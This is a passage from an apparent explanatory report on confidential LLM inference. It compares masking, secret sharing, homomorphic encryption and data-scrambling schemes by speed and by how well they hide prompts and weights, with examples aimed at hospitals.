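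The researchers therefore tested Maverick's private mode inside one machine, with a trusted H200 GPU as the customer and an untrusted one as the server. It generated 18 to 22 tokens per second with Qwen2.5, a model with 72 billion weights, excluding the time to prepare the masks. MOSAIC, a similar system, generated 1.8 tokens per second with three untrusted GPUs, including that time. MOSAIC also hides the weights but doesn't check the results. *Inference economics* predicts 135 tokens per second for ordinary inference on a 70-billion-weight model, so Maverick is about six or seven times slower.

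In a rented data centre, the trusted GPU would probably run in a protected environment, so the design would again depend on the chip maker. An H200 has enough memory to hold a compressed copy of the 72-billion-weight model, so a hospital that owned one could run the model without a provider. The design therefore mainly helps an operator that has too few trusted GPUs for its users.

### Schemes that only scramble the data

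Some designs that need less computation give the provider altered activations instead of encrypted ones. The alteration may be a shuffle, added noise or a few replaced words.

Shuffling activations protects a prompt poorly when the model's weights are public. The provider can run every possible first token through the early layers and see which one produces the activations it received, then do the same for the second token, and so on. For a 500-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes at most 50 million trials. Shuffling doesn't prevent this, because the provider can sort both sets of activations before comparing them.

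Noise makes the match less certain, but enough noise to prevent it may also spoil the answer. *SpliTEE* uses differential privacy, which measures how much the noisy data can reveal about the input. The paper assumes that the provider knows the model and tries to reconstruct the prompt, which is the right test for such a scheme. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) replaces sensitive tokens with similar ones before the text leaves the customer's machine. Related medical terms can count as similar, so a replacement might change the model's diagnosis.

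Masks also fail if they come from too small a set. Suppose a scheme always masks a pair of numbers by adding a multiple of (1, 2). If the customer's pair is (12, 30) and the multiplier is 470, the provider receives (482, 970). The provider can double the first number and subtract the second, which cancels the mask and leaves 2 × 12 − 30 = −6. *Maverick* reports a leak of this general kind in an earlier scheme, *Slalom at the Carnival*, which had claimed to keep inputs private.

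Scrambled weights have similar problems. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks ArrowCloak, a scheme for disguising weights used outside a protected environment, by exploiting structure that the disguise leaves in place. A customer should ask for a proof of what the provider can learn, since a scheme that resists known attacks may still fail against new ones.

### Jobs that are practical today

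| Method | Model and hardware | Private speed | Ordinary speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption (THOR, 2024) | BERT-Base, one GPU | About 10 minutes for 128 tokens | Well under a second |
| Multi-party computation (Ma and colleagues) | BERT-large, two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 3.0 seconds for 128 tokens | Well under a second |
| Multi-party computation with checks (Pal and colleagues) | Llama-2, 7 billion weights, A100 | 22.1 seconds per token | 0.0025 seconds (Llama 3, 8 billion) |
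| Masking (*Maverick*) | Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights, two H200s | About 0.05 seconds per token | 0.007 seconds (predicted, 70 billion) |

Secret sharing is already practical for sums, averages and scores with public weights, because each provider does little more than ordinary arithmetic. Several hospitals could use it to count cases of a rare disease without showing one another their records.

Running small language models this way is feasible for modest batches. At Ma and colleagues' speed, classifying 1,000 short tissue reports would take 50 minutes but use up 37 TB of keys. The hospital would rarely need this for a public model, since BERT-large runs on an ordinary laptop. The method makes more sense when the model's owner won't hand over the weights, or when the input combines data from organisations that won't share it.

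Neither method is fast enough for conversation with a large model. A hospital that wants to use such a model but can't run it on its own machines is better served by protected hardware, as long as it trusts the chip maker and anyone who can open the server. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that this hardware slowed inference by only a few per cent.
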